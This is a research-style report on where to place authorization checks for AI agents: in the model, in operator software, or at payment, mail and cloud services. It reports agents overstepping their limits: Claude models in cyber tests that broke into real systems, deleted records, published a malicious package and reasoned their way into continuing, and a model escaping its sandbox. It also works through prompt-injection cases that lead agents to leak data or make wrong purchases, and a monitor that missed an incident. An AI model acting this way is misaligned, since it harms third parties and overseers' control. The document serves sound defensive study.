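A user who notices the planted email may want to cancel the assistant's permission. How quickly the cancellation takes effect depends on how services verify tokens. A service that can verify a token entirely by itself does so quickly, but it has no way to detect that the user has canceled the permission. Subramanian and Sengupta call revocation in that case extremely hard or even impossible.

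They weigh three ways to make a withdrawn permission take effect. Tokens can expire after about five minutes, so a withdrawn permission soon lapses, but agents have to keep renewing them. The service can look up every grant in the chain before it acts, which catches a withdrawal at any level but takes longer as the chain grows. They consider this delay acceptable in most cases. Or the grantor can publish a compact cryptographic summary of the valid tokens for services to check against, which requires much more complicated cryptography. Macaroons suit the short-lived approach because they take so little computation to make that each can last for only seconds.

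A faster check still can't undo what has already happened. As Zhou and Zhang explain, cutting off access to the mailbox stops further reading, but the agent keeps whatever it has copied. Changing a token also can't retrieve the summary once Bob has it. A service may still be able to stop a request it has accepted but not finished. To stop a message scheduled for tomorrow morning, the mail service would have to link it to the permission behind it and check that permission again before sending.

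The user may not know which of these situations applies. If the railway's reply to a purchase gets lost, revoking the permission prevents a second attempt but doesn't show whether the first one succeeded. Only the railway can confirm that, so it would need to keep a record of each request and let the operator ask about it. Until the railway answers, the operator should count the ticket as bought. Otherwise it might free up the allowance and let another agent buy a second one.

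### Authority that arrives with the result

An agent can also gain new powers from a call that everyone approved. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that allows an agent to spend $20 on one isolated cloud computer with read-only access. The agent orders it, and the price, the recipient of the payment and the scope of the order are all correct. But the machine the provider delivers comes with a connection to outside networks and an administrator's credential, and nobody decided whether the agent should have that credential.

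A spending limit may not detect such a gain. In another of their examples, an agent signs up for four free services under four names, although the task permits only one. In a third, the agent gets a refund but keeps the credential it bought. Attenuation doesn't help either, because the provider issues the new credential, which is not a weaker copy of the one the agent used to order it.

Some cloud providers already check part of this. Zhu and Wang note that Amazon's cloud service requires one permission to start a machine and another to give it a particular role, and that Google's has a comparable rule. Their design covers any resource an agent acquires. A *broker*, a program between the agent and the provider, receives whatever the provider returns and withholds it from the agent. The broker reads the provider's records to find out what the new resource can actually do, compares this with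 the limits of the task, and only then gives the agent a restricted way to use it.

In 60 test sequences, the design's rules accepted all 20 harmless ones and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a separate test with Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, both harmless cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorized request to start a container. Zhu and Wang wrote the test cases, so the results mainly show that the software follows its rules. The guarantee holds only if every use of a new resource passes through the broker and the provider's records are authentic and complete enough to judge that use.

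A cloud provider can make the first of these judgments without a broker. If the order states what the new machine may do, the provider can refuse to attach any further permissions. Limiting the agent to one free sign-up is harder, because a provider would have to link four names to the same task. If the agent had spread the sign-ups over four providers, each would see only one customer opening one account.

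## How payment networks limit what an agent can spend

The bank that issues a card receives a request for every charge, so it can add up purchases that an agent spreads across several sellers. Banks and card networks have limited spending this way for decades, and since autumn 2025 several companies have extended the limits to purchases by agents.

### The path of a card payment

To pay for the train ticket, the assistant gives the railway the details of the user's card. A request for the money then passes through four organizations, and each can stop it:

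1. The railway, or *merchant*, can turn down an order that its own software flags as suspicious.
2. The railway's bank, the *acquirer*, can refuse to handle the charge.
3. The *card network*, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries the request to the user's bank. It can reject a card number that is valid only at some other merchant.
4. The user's bank, the *issuer*, checks that the card is active, that the account can cover the charge and that the charge fits any limits on the card. It then approves or declines.

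The answer returns along the same route within seconds, and the money is transferred later. The issuer can also ask the user to confirm the purchase, for instance in a banking app. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) keeps this step. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the confirmation request to appear on a screen that no language model controls, which is meant to keep a hijacked agent from answering it.

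The authorization request for a card payment names the merchant, its line of business and the amount, but normally doesn't list the goods. The card's issuer can therefore enforce "railways only" or "at most $200", but it can't distinguish a ticket for Tuesday from one for Wednesday.

Issuers and payment processors also estimate how likely each charge is to be fraudulent, using signals such as the amount, the place and the cardholder's past purchases. They block charges that score above a threshold. A lower threshold stops more fraud but also more honest purchases. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, documentation from a large payment processor, lists five risks that Stripe may score for a seller, including a stolen card and use by a bot. The bot score is hard to interpret when the customer has sent a program to shop. Fraud scoring is also unlikely to catch a hijacked assistant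 that buys the wrong $180 ticket from the user's regular railway, because the charge looks like the user's usual purchases.

### Card tokens and spending limits

A *card token* is a substitute for the card number. The network keeps the record that links the token to the real card, and it can restrict the token to one merchant or one device. A thief who copies a token restricted to a railway can't spend it in a shop. Unlike the holder of a macaroon, who can add caveats to the macaroon itself, the holder of a card token can't add limits, because they are in the network's records. Visa bases its token service on the industry specification EMV Payment Tokenization.

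According to PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* (2026), a merchant, an issuer and a network must all recognize an agent as authorized before it can buy anything, and tokens are becoming the way they do this. On September 17, 2026, Mastercard introduced a virtual card that a person can give to an agent. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the cardholder can cap the agent's spending, limit it to certain retailers or require approval before checkout.

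Suppose the user gives the assistant such a card, which works only at the railway and only up to $200. If planted text leads the assistant to order a $900 first-class ticket, the payment fails. A $180 payment to a different seller fails too. But if the assistant buys a $180 ticket for the wrong day, the payment goes through, because the seller and the amount are allowed.

The card blocks a second $180 ticket only if its $200 limit applies to total spending rather than to each purchase. Even then, the agent could buy two $90 tickets when the user wanted only one.

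Businesses have the same problem. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can stay within its card limit and still exceed its purchasing authority. If a company has approved a renewal with a named supplier, buying from a cheaper seller falls outside that approval. Restricting the card to the approved supplier would block that purchase, but the agent could still renew the wrong product. In one study that PYMNTS cites, 61% of firms reserved real-time identity checks for high-value or high-risk payments, so a mistaken $180 purchase would probably not trigger one.

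Like caveats that the user's own software adds to a macaroon, these limits don't protect the railway from a dishonest user, because the cardholder can lift them. For that protection, the railway relies on the checks the issuer applies to every card.

### Recognizing an approved agent

Merchants have spent years blocking bots, and a legitimate shopping agent can look just like the ones they want to keep out. In October 2025 Visa announced the Trusted Agent Protocol to help merchants tell the two apart. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, Visa vets an agent and issues it a signing key. The agent then signs its requests to a merchant's website. As Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains, the merchant rebuilds the signed text from the request and checks the signature with the agent's public key. A valid signature shows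 that the request came from an approved agent and wasn't altered on the way.

The request can also include details that help the merchant recognize the customer, and a field Visa calls "Agent Intent", which states the product the agent is trying to view or buy. That may not be what the user wants. As with OAuth tokens tied to a key, a hijacked assistant can still produce a valid signature, here for the wrong ticket. The railway can confirm who is asking, but it has no record of the user's instructions.

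Mastercard's programme, Agent Pay, identifies agents in a similar way. It is adopting Web Bot Auth, a way for bots and agents to sign their web requests, and American Express plans to use it too, according to Digital Transactions. Mastercard also has a record, called Verifiable Intent, of who authorized an agent to shop and what it was authorized to buy. Sataua reports that Mastercard presents this record as a way to help resolve disputes.

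In September 2026, Mastercard had just released its virtual card, while Visa said it was still deploying Intelligent Commerce, its wider product for agents. Both had released tools for managing the risks of agents. Adams (2026), in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*, reports that they were also working with Ant International, a payments company, on a shared protocol for identifying agents.

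### Signed mandates in Google's protocol

AP2 goes further than recognizing the agent by sending the user's limits to the parties that can enforce them. Its designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so the protocol treats every agent and language model as a potential attacker. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also requires that deterministic software, not a model, perform every check.

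The user's permission takes the form of *mandates*, which are signed statements of what the agent may do. A *checkout mandate* goes to the merchant and covers the goods. A *payment mandate* goes to the companies that handle the card and covers the money. Each can be *open*, meaning that it sets limits for a purchase the agent hasn't chosen yet, or *closed*, meaning that it approves one exact purchase. If the user wants the assistant to buy the train ticket unattended, the process runs as follows:

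1. The assistant drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate lists the acceptable tickets and a quantity of one. The payment mandate allows at most $200, payable only to the railway.
2. A *trusted surface*, a screen run by ordinary software, shows both to the user. The user confirms with a fingerprint, for example, and the trusted surface signs them. The mandates include the assistant's public key, so nobody else can use them.
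3. The assistant picks a ticket. The railway returns a signed checkout with the exact ticket and price.
4. The assistant signs two closed mandates with its own key. One accepts this checkout, and the other approves the payment for it.
5. The assistant sends both payment mandates to the *credential provider*, the company that supplies the card details, such as a digital wallet. This company verifies the signatures and the limits, and returns a payment token. It may consult the card network first.
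6. The assistant sends the token and both checkout mandates to the railway. The railway confirms that the order is the one it signed and that it meets the user's conditions, and then requests payment.
7. The railway's payment processor verifies that the token belongs to this order. The issuer can still decline the charge.

The two closed mandates refer to the same order, but the payment mandate doesn't describe the goods. If *C* is the railway's signed checkout, it contains only the fingerprint

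*h* = H(*C*),

where H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that nobody can turn back. The credential provider can therefore verify the price and the payee without learning where the user is going. A railway sells a limited number of tickets, so a curious company might compute the fingerprint of every possible order and look for a match. AP2 prevents this by requiring a type of signature that includes random data, which makes the fingerprint unpredictable.

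An example in AP2's documentation has the same $200 cap. The user approves one particular pair of sneakers from one shop, the mandates expire after an hour, and the agent buys the sneakers for $199. Applied to the train ticket, the two sets of conditions would stop different mistakes:

| Order the assistant places | Credential provider: pay only the railway, at most $200 | Railway: one ticket from the approved list |
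|---|---|---|
| A $900 first-class ticket | Refuses | Refuses |
| A $180 ticket from another seller | Refuses | Does not receive the order |
| A $180 ticket for the wrong day | Accepts | Refuses |
| Two approved tickets at $90 each, in one order | Accepts | Refuses |
| A second approved ticket at $180, in a separate order | Accepts, unless it tracks earlier orders | Accepts, unless it tracks earlier orders |

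The third row is the main advance over a card limit, but it works only if the user approved specific tickets. If the mandate accepts any ticket the railway sells, the wrong one passes. The assistant also drafts the mandates, so text it read earlier could have led it to list the wrong day. The user would then have to notice the error on the trusted surface.

The last row describes a weakness in AP2's own rules. An agent must not reuse an open mandate unless it has received a rejection of its first attempt. Credential providers, networks and payment processors may refuse a repeated use, but AP2 does not require them to. The rule against buying twice therefore applies to the agent, which the protocol treats as a potential attacker. Users who want repeated purchases can set a total budget and a maximum number of payments, and whoever checks those conditions has to keep a running count.

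The payment network is also poorly placed to check the goods, because it earns money when an order is approved. A dishonest seller could accept an order that breaks the user's conditions, and the credential provider would have only a hash of the order. Comparing the mandates during a dispute could reveal the breach, but the current version of AP2 doesn't include an automated way for the other companies to obtain the checkout mandate.

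The versions differ in whose signature the merchant relies on. In one, the user's own key signs the mandates. In another, the company that provides the agent signs for its users, and merchants keep a list of companies they trust to do so. The second version is simpler for users, but the signature proves only that the company says the user consented, and a dishonest company on the list could claim consent that the user never gave.

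When the user is present, AP2 skips the open mandates, and the user approves the exact ticket and price. This protects against buying a ticket for the wrong day if the user reads the screen. Many shoppers may prefer to approve purchases themselves. In a survey for the payments company ACI Worldwide, cited by Sataua, only 7% of US and UK fashion shoppers would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions they had set.

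Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for logging in without passwords. The alliance's working groups are standardizing version 0.2.

### Tokens that limit the seller

Stripe and OpenAI use a simpler design. Stripe's *shared payment token* lets a seller charge a card without receiving its full number. In Stripe's documentation, "agent" includes the application that collects the buyer's payment details. That application creates a token for one seller, with a currency, a maximum amount and an expiry time, and can revoke it at any time. The seller can see the card's brand and last four digits, the token's limits and possibly the fraud scores.

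OpenAI's version works the same way for purchases in ChatGPT. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the buyer saves a card in ChatGPT, and OpenAI sends the payment details and limits directly to the merchant's payment processor. The processor returns a single-use token, which OpenAI forwards to the merchant to complete the order. The merchant remains the seller and processes the payment as it would any other. Stripe's token was the first to meet this specification.

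The cap on a shared payment token serves a different purpose from the cap on a virtual card. According to Stripe, the agent sets the maximum to match the transaction total. The cap would be $180 for a $180 ticket and $900 for a $900 ticket. This stops a seller from charging more than the agreed price and makes a stolen token nearly worthless, but it doesn't stop the agent from agreeing to the wrong price. The card or the application's software would have to enforce the user's own $200 limit.

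Stripe's description of the token includes no signature from the user. The seller has to trust that the application obtained consent, much as it does when an agent's provider signs an AP2 mandate. Stripe's documentation still marked the tokens as a private preview in June 2026. Stripe has made them work with Visa's and Mastercard's tokens and with the lenders Affirm and Klarna, according to American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*.

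### Getting the money back

Card payments also have a remedy for charges that pass every check. In a *chargeback*, the cardholder disputes a charge with the issuer, typically on the grounds that they never authorized the purchase or that the goods didn't arrive. The issuer can then take the money back from the merchant through the network. The merchant can contest this with evidence, such as proof of delivery, and the network's rules determine who bears the loss.

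The wrong $180 ticket fits neither of these well. The user gave the agent the card, and the railway delivered exactly what the agent ordered. A signed mandate listing the permitted tickets would help the user, because it would show that the railway had accepted an order outside the list. A mandate containing only a price limit and the railway's name would support the railway's case instead.

Mastercard told Sataua that purchases made through its agent products would have the same protections as other card purchases. When asked who would be responsible for an agent's incorrect or unauthorized purchase, the company referred to Verifiable Intent but did not say who would bear the loss. A record of the instructions can show that the agent departed from them, but someone still has to decide whether the user, the agent's provider, the merchant or a bank should pay.

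Other ways of moving money offer less protection. According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), which uses data from payment companies across the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), customers bore 38% of the losses from card fraud in 2024. They bore around 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers, in which the payer's bank sends money directly to another account. Even for cards, the customers' share ranged from 12% in some countries to more than 87% in others. Recovery may also be getting harder, since the value of fraudulent payments of all kinds rose by 17% in 2024 while the losses rose by 23%.

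### Evidence from payment fraud

European rules require *strong customer authentication* for many electronic payments, which means the payer must confirm with two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint. In 2024, the fraud rate for card payments within the European Economic Area was twice as high without this step as with it. When the merchant's bank was outside the area, where the rules may not apply, the rate without it was three times as high by value and four times by number of payments.

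These comparisons don't isolate the effect of authentication, because the payments differ in other ways. Contactless purchases in shops are often exempt from strong authentication and had a fraud rate close to zero, while exempt online purchases had much higher rates. Credit transfers show the reverse pattern, with more fraud among the strongly authenticated payments. The EBA and ECB attribute this to the kinds of transfers that are exempt, such as those between a customer's own accounts, which offer little to a criminal.

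An open AP2 mandate also gives the user a weaker role than confirming a payment on the spot would. The closest parallel in the European data is a charge a merchant initiates under an earlier agreement, such as a subscription, where the customer authenticates only when setting up the agreement. In the second half of 2024, fraud accounted for 0.12% of the value of such remote card payments, compared with 0.031% for all card payments. The second figure includes purchases in shops, so part of the gap comes from the difference between paying online and in person.

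The data are less informative about limits on who can receive money. Customers can put a payee on a trusted list, and later payments to that payee need no strong authentication. For remote card payments to payees on these lists, the fraud rate fell from 0.19% in the second half of 2022 to 0.02% two years later. For credit transfers, the fraud rate was higher for payees on trusted lists than overall. Customers were not randomly assigned to use the lists, so neither result shows how the lists themselves affect fraud.

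A card token that works at only one merchant is much less useful to a thief than stolen card details, which accounted for 56% of the value of remote card fraud in 2024. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to compare fraud on tokenized and untokenized payments at similar merchants during the same period. Merchants that adopt tokens early may have better security in general, so a simple comparison could overstate the effect.

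The networks' own totals don't settle this. Visa reported preventing $40 billion in fraud between October 2022 and September 2023, nearly double the year before, according to VentureBeat. That figure covers all of Visa's controls, not just tokens, and has no comparison group. It may also have risen because criminals attempted more fraud.

A hijacked agent is more like a manipulated payer than a stolen card, because the genuine credentials approve a payment that the account holder doesn't want. Manipulation of the payer accounted for more than half of the value of credit-transfer fraud in 2024, but only 9% of remote card fraud. When it announced these figures, the EBA (2025) said strong authentication is effective against the types of fraud it was designed for, and called for new approaches to manipulation. The European card data are therefore good evidence that such checks work against thieves,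 but weak evidence that they would stop an agent misled by planted text.

### Why other resources are harder to protect

Payments are well suited to resource-side checks. A few large networks connect most cards to most merchants, and each can set rules that all its members must follow. Every payment has an amount and a payee in standard fields, so a limit of $200 means the same thing to every bank. Banks can measure their fraud losses and compare them with the cost of prevention. They can also often refund a bad charge.

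Email also has a standard field for the recipient, but no network can require every mail provider to honour a permission to email Alice but not Bob. The harm from a leaked summary is harder to measure than a financial loss, because it depends on what the summary contains and what Bob does with it. No provider can reverse the leak. Deleting a file is more like making a payment, because a storage service that keeps backups can restore the file.

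Even within payments, the advantages vary with the method and the purchase. AP2 already has a sample in which an agent pays through x402, a protocol for digital currencies, where no card issuer can reverse the payment. If the assistant buys a ticket for Wednesday when the user has to travel on Tuesday, a full refund won't get the user a seat if Tuesday's train has since sold out.

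## Which threats each placement stops

A $200 card limit caps what a hijacked assistant can spend, and also what a thief who has copied the card can spend, but it doesn't stop a summary from going to Bob. The table compares the three placements on ten threats, assuming that each check exists and works as intended. This assumption makes resource-side checks look better than they are, because a mail service that offers only a "send mail" scope, for example, can't enforce anything narrower.

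| Threat | Model guardrail | Operator-run check | Resource-side check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | Stops most attacks, without a guarantee | Stops actions outside the task's rules | Stops actions outside the permission it issued |
| Honest mistakes | Weak, since the same model made the mistake | Catches those that break a limit | Catches those that break a limit, and can sometimes undo the rest |
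| An agent that pursues its task recklessly | Reduces it | Strong if the sandbox holds | Refuses access it never gave, unless the agent breaks in |
| A malicious operator with an open-weight model | None | None | The only one left |
| Stolen credentials | None | Makes theft from the agent harder | Can make a stolen credential useless |
| A dishonest service | May notice something odd | Limits what the agent sends it | Only at other, honest services |
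| Misuse within a granted permission | Can judge the purpose | Only if a rule covers it | Can use its own records, but not the purpose |
| Harm assembled across services | Only if the model has all the steps in its input | Strongest, if every call passes it | Weak, unless one provider runs every service involved |
| Disclosure of data already read | May decline to pass it on | Can track where data came from | Can only limit what it releases |
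| Actions on the operator's own machine | May refuse | Strong if the sandbox holds | None from outside |

### Planted instructions and honest mistakes

A guardrail is meant to stop the model from obeying the stranger's email. The other two kinds of check block the message to Bob because he isn't on a list of approved recipients. This is useful even when the model resists nearly every attack. If the agent has only one route to the mailbox, the list restricts a hijacked agent equally well whether the operator or the mail service applies it. But a list applied by the mail service can also protect users whose operator never set one up.

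The assistant can also make a mistake when nobody has planted anything, such as ordering a ticket for Wednesday instead of Tuesday. Training against attacks doesn't help with this. The operator's software or the railway can catch the error if the permission specifies the date. For errors nobody anticipated, the railway may still be able to undo the order afterwards, though Zhou and Zhang note that only some services can cancel a submitted request.

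A less obvious mistake is to choose a plan that needs more access than the task does. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent preparing a report can process approved records locally, or it can retrieve a broader dataset and send it to a hosted analysis service. Either way the report is good enough. The second plan needs every permission it asks for, so a check of each request finds nothing excessive. Let *G* be the permissions the agent already has and *A*(*π*) those that a plan *π* requires. Zhou and Zhang would have the agent first look for an adequate plan with

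*A*(*π*) ⊆ *G*

and ask for more access only if it finds none. A service can't make this comparison, because it receives only the requests of the plan the agent picked.

### Agents that go too far

An agent can also do damage by pursuing its task with too little regard for anything else. The best-documented cases come from security tests that AI companies ran on their own models. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems. In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

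- Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. It recognized that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and then got into a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into systems that had nothing to do with the test, and stopped when it realized they were real.
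- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task.

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described the three incidents the company then knew of as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, Anthropic had revised this view. It now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record with stronger hints that the systems were real, it generally continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

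Training seems to help. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time, which is still a lot. Anthropic is cautious about how well these figures predict behaviour outside a simulation.

The models in the incidents had their usual safety training, but not the classifiers that Anthropic puts around its released models. When the company later ran its safeguards on the three incidents it had studied in depth, the classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity content would have blocked all three, and those in auto mode would have blocked two. Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to the same mistaken conclusion as the model, that the setting was simulated. A check that relies on the agent's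 own account can share the agent's errors. Anthropic ran these tests on incidents it already knew about, so the results don't show how many new ones the safeguards would catch.

The most important missing check was an ordinary one on the operator's side, isolating the test environments from the internet. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But isolation can fail even when set up correctly. In July, according to Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

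Resource-side permissions did little in these cases, because the companies had not given the models any. A token that permits one message to Alice restricts only callers who present it. In the three incidents that Anthropic reported first, the models got in through basic weaknesses such as weak passwords. In Anderson's terms, the system did not always invoke the monitor. Permission checks therefore depend on the resource's defences against break-ins. Neither of the two companies that Anthropic had reached by July had noticed anything.

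The public registry where Mythos 5 published its package is a different case, because the model had registered an account there and was using a permission the registry had given it. The registry's security systems removed the package, but only after it had been available for about an hour.

Another incident involved no misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took a series of unauthorized actions. According to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, the institute's report identifies human review and good security practice as critical to limiting the damage.

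### Callers with no guardrails

An operator who intends fraud can download an open-weight model and run it without Progent, a classifier or a sandbox. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, quoted in CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), says the safeguards on the older open models that attackers use are easy to overcome. The developer of a hosted model can cut off a customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations in seven areas of harm that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. No developer can cut off an attacker who runs the model on their own computer, so of the three placements, only a check at the resource can still block the agent's requests.

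Findings from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) are encouraging about how much checks at resources can stop. In November 2026 the agency reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks, by attackers who combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. It said that good security practice and diligent technical controls could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency found no new weaknesses among those the attackers exploited. It also described the attacks as noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warned that future tools might be stealthier.

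This is good evidence for putting effort into the resource, the one part of the path that such an attacker doesn't control. It is weaker evidence for capability tokens, because the NCSC was mostly talking about fixing known flaws and controlling who gets in, rather than limiting what an admitted agent may do. Its statement also covers only attacks it knows about. Victims can miss even an attack that would be easy to detect, as the two companies that hadn't noticed Claude in their systems did.

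The November view may not last, either. A week later the NCSC published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC did so because two AI models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. Once attackers have models that good, a service's operators could fix every weakness they know of and still leave it open to attack through one they don't. The NCSC advised exposing less to the internet and installing security fixes within hours.

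Checks at the resource also work better against stolen credentials, for a similar reason. A thief who has the user's mail token can use it without going through the user's assistant, which bypasses both the assistant's guardrails and the operator's gateway. The operator can make theft less likely by keeping credentials where the agent can't read them, but that doesn't help if they leak from somewhere else. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems in tests during the summer of 2026. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that most got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials.

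A service can make a leaked credential useless by letting it expire within minutes or by tying it to a private key. Mythos 5 entered the security company's database with credentials leaked from another of the company's machines. Those credentials alone would not have worked if the database had also required proof of a key stored elsewhere.

### When the service is dishonest

Checks at the resource don't help if the provider is dishonest, because the provider runs them. Suppose a travel tool starts forwarding its customers' itineraries to an advertiser. Its name and the inputs it accepts stay the same, so the agent's call doesn't reveal the change. Zhou and Zhang suggest comparing a tool's code, its developer's description and its network traffic from one version to the next, and reviewing the user's permission if the tool now discloses more. They also cite a system in which providers sign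 each version of a tool's definition. The signature identifies who published the definition, but a provider can sign a false one.

The operator's safest response is to send the tool less. Resource-side checks can also contain the damage from a dishonest service, as long as an honest one applies them. For example, the bank can cap what the railway charges, and a mail service that enforces audience restriction will reject a token meant for the railway.

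### Permissions that allow the harm

A guardrail's main advantage is against harmful actions the agent is permitted to take, such as when planted text gets an assistant to mark an urgent message as read. Operator-run rules help only if someone foresaw the case. There is little evidence on how often such attacks succeed. Narisetty and colleagues did not test attacks that use only authorized actions, but say they will study them next.

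Checks at a resource can detect some misuses of a permission more easily than others. In June 2026, attackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over more than 20,000 Instagram accounts. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* explains that the assistant had permission to make the changes the attackers requested. A separate part of Meta's system should have verified that each account belonged to the person asking, but that check never ran. The attack lasted about six weeks.

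Stack Overflow argues that a more capable model would have handed over the same accounts. That is convincing in this case, because nothing a stranger types in a chat can prove who owns an account. Meta's own records showed who owned the accounts, so a check at the resource could have stopped the attack whatever the assistant believed. For the urgent email, a check would depend on what the user wanted, and the mail service has no record of that. Before choosing a resource-side check, it helps to ask whether the resource has the fact the check needs.

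### A document that leaks through two services

Some harm comes from steps that are each fine alone. Suppose a buyer at a furniture company gives an assistant two jobs. It should summarize a file of negotiating notes for the buyer's manager, and it should email Carol, who works for a supplier, to confirm Thursday's meeting. The notes include the highest price the company is willing to pay. One company runs the file store and another runs the mail service, and both issue narrow permissions:

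- the file store allows the assistant to read this one file;
- the mail service allows it to write to the manager and to Carol, and to nobody else.

Carol's last email contains planted text asking for "background figures". The assistant opens the file, and the file store accepts the request because the permission covers it. The assistant then emails Carol to confirm the meeting and includes the maximum price. The mail service accepts the email because Carol is on the list.

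Both services enforced their permissions correctly. Narrowing the list helped with Bob but wouldn't help here, because Carol belongs on it. The buyer wanted the assistant to read the file and to write to Carol, so if each service can check only its own request, the services can prevent the leak only by refusing something the buyer asked for.

The rule the buyer needs is about how the two requests are connected. For a message *m*, let *D*(*m*) be the set of documents that influenced it and *T*(*m*) the people it is addressed to. For a document *d*, let *L*(*d*) be the people who may read it. The message is safe to send if

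*T*(*m*) ⊆ *L*(*d*) for every *d* in *D*(*m*).

The notes are for employees only, so Carol is not in *L*(notes) and the message fails. The mail service can't apply this rule because it doesn't have *D*(*m*). Software that tracks data the way FIDES does can apply it because it was running when the assistant opened the file.

FIDES's strictness is a drawback here too, because a planning model that has read the notes can't send Carol even a plain "See you on Thursday". Running the two jobs in separate sessions avoids this.

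Yes-or-no questions, which FIDES allows, are risky when the answer controls a release. Zhou and Zhang give the example "is this draft approved for external release?", where one false yes can let a confidential document out. The software must also confirm that whoever answered had the right to decide.

If a single company ran both the file store and the mail service, it could look for the leak by comparing the message with the file. That would catch a copied paragraph, but probably not a single price mentioned in a friendly sentence. If separate companies ran them, the file store could attach a label to the notes, and the mail service could refuse to deliver labelled material to outsiders. But the label would have to pass through the agent's software, where a malicious operator could remove it.

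The same leak can happen slowly. The assistant might read the notes on Monday and write to Carol on Friday, during a different job, so withdrawing its access to the file on Tuesday would come too late. Zhou and Zhang describe one system that keeps a history of disclosures across tasks, and another that limits how much private data an agent receives. The file store can do something like the second by returning the notes without prices if the summary doesn't need them.

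### The operator's own machine

When an agent deletes a folder on the laptop it runs on, no outside service receives a request. The laptop's operating system can refuse the deletion, but the operator controls the operating system, so a resource-side check here is the same as an operator-run check.

Problems at a service can also start on the agent's side. Anthropic describes an earlier case in which Claude Mythos Preview used low-level access to running programs to search for user credentials. Until an agent uses such a credential, only checks on the agent's side can catch what it is doing.

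Sandboxes have to check what a name refers to, as Hardy's compiler needed to. A rule may permit changes to a particular file, while the name the agent supplies leads to another. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that identifies the object a name refers to before authorizing the operation, then checks again that the operation reaches that object when it runs.

### Agents in a logged-in browser

Many of the advantages of placing checks at the resource depend on the agent having its own credential, which the service can restrict. An agent built into a web browser may not have one. After a user logs in, the site recognizes them by a cookie, a piece of data that the browser attaches to each request. The security company Trail of Bits tested several such browsers, and its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* reports that they automatically reuse the user's cookies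 for the agent's requests. A mail site then receives the same cookie whether the user or the agent pressed "send".

The agent has the user's full authority at every site where the user is logged in. Trail of Bits used text planted on one site to make agents leak information from another, and found that the models' training did little to prevent this. That finding applies only to the unnamed products it tested, and the best current models resist such text much better.

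The service's first problem is detecting agents, because it can't give them narrower permissions than people if it can't tell the two apart. Schemes like Visa's let agents sign their requests, but people don't sign theirs, so an unsigned request could come from either. Amazon v. Perplexity, a lawsuit over automated shopping, is partly about whether a browser agent has to identify itself. A service can still use checks that it applies to everyone. For example, a bank that asks for confirmation on a separate device before every large transfer doesn't need to know whether an agent started it, as long as the agent can't give the confirmation itself.

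Trail of Bits places its remedies in the browser. The simplest is to run the agent in a separate browser without the user's logins, which removes the danger but also much of the convenience. It also proposes extending the *same-origin policy*, a browser rule that restricts how one site can access another's data. The browser would list the sites and files the agent had loaded during a session. If the list held one site, the agent could send requests only to that site, and if it held more than one, the agent could send none, because nobody could tell which of them had influenced the model.

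This rule would have protected the furniture company, because an assistant that had loaded both the notes and the mail site could no longer send anything. In the original errand, the assistant could still send the summary to Bob, since the stranger's email and the outgoing message both belong to the mail site. It also couldn't buy the train ticket after reading the mailbox without starting a new session. Treating an origin as the owner of its content works well when each site publishes its own pages, but a mailbox contains text written by other people.

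### A test that would compare the placements

Much of the table rests on argument because published tests seldom compare placements. For instance, Progent, CaMeL and AgentCap all run on the operator's side, so comparing them doesn't show what a stricter mail service would add. A better experiment would give the same agents the same tasks under all eight combinations of the three placements switched on or off.

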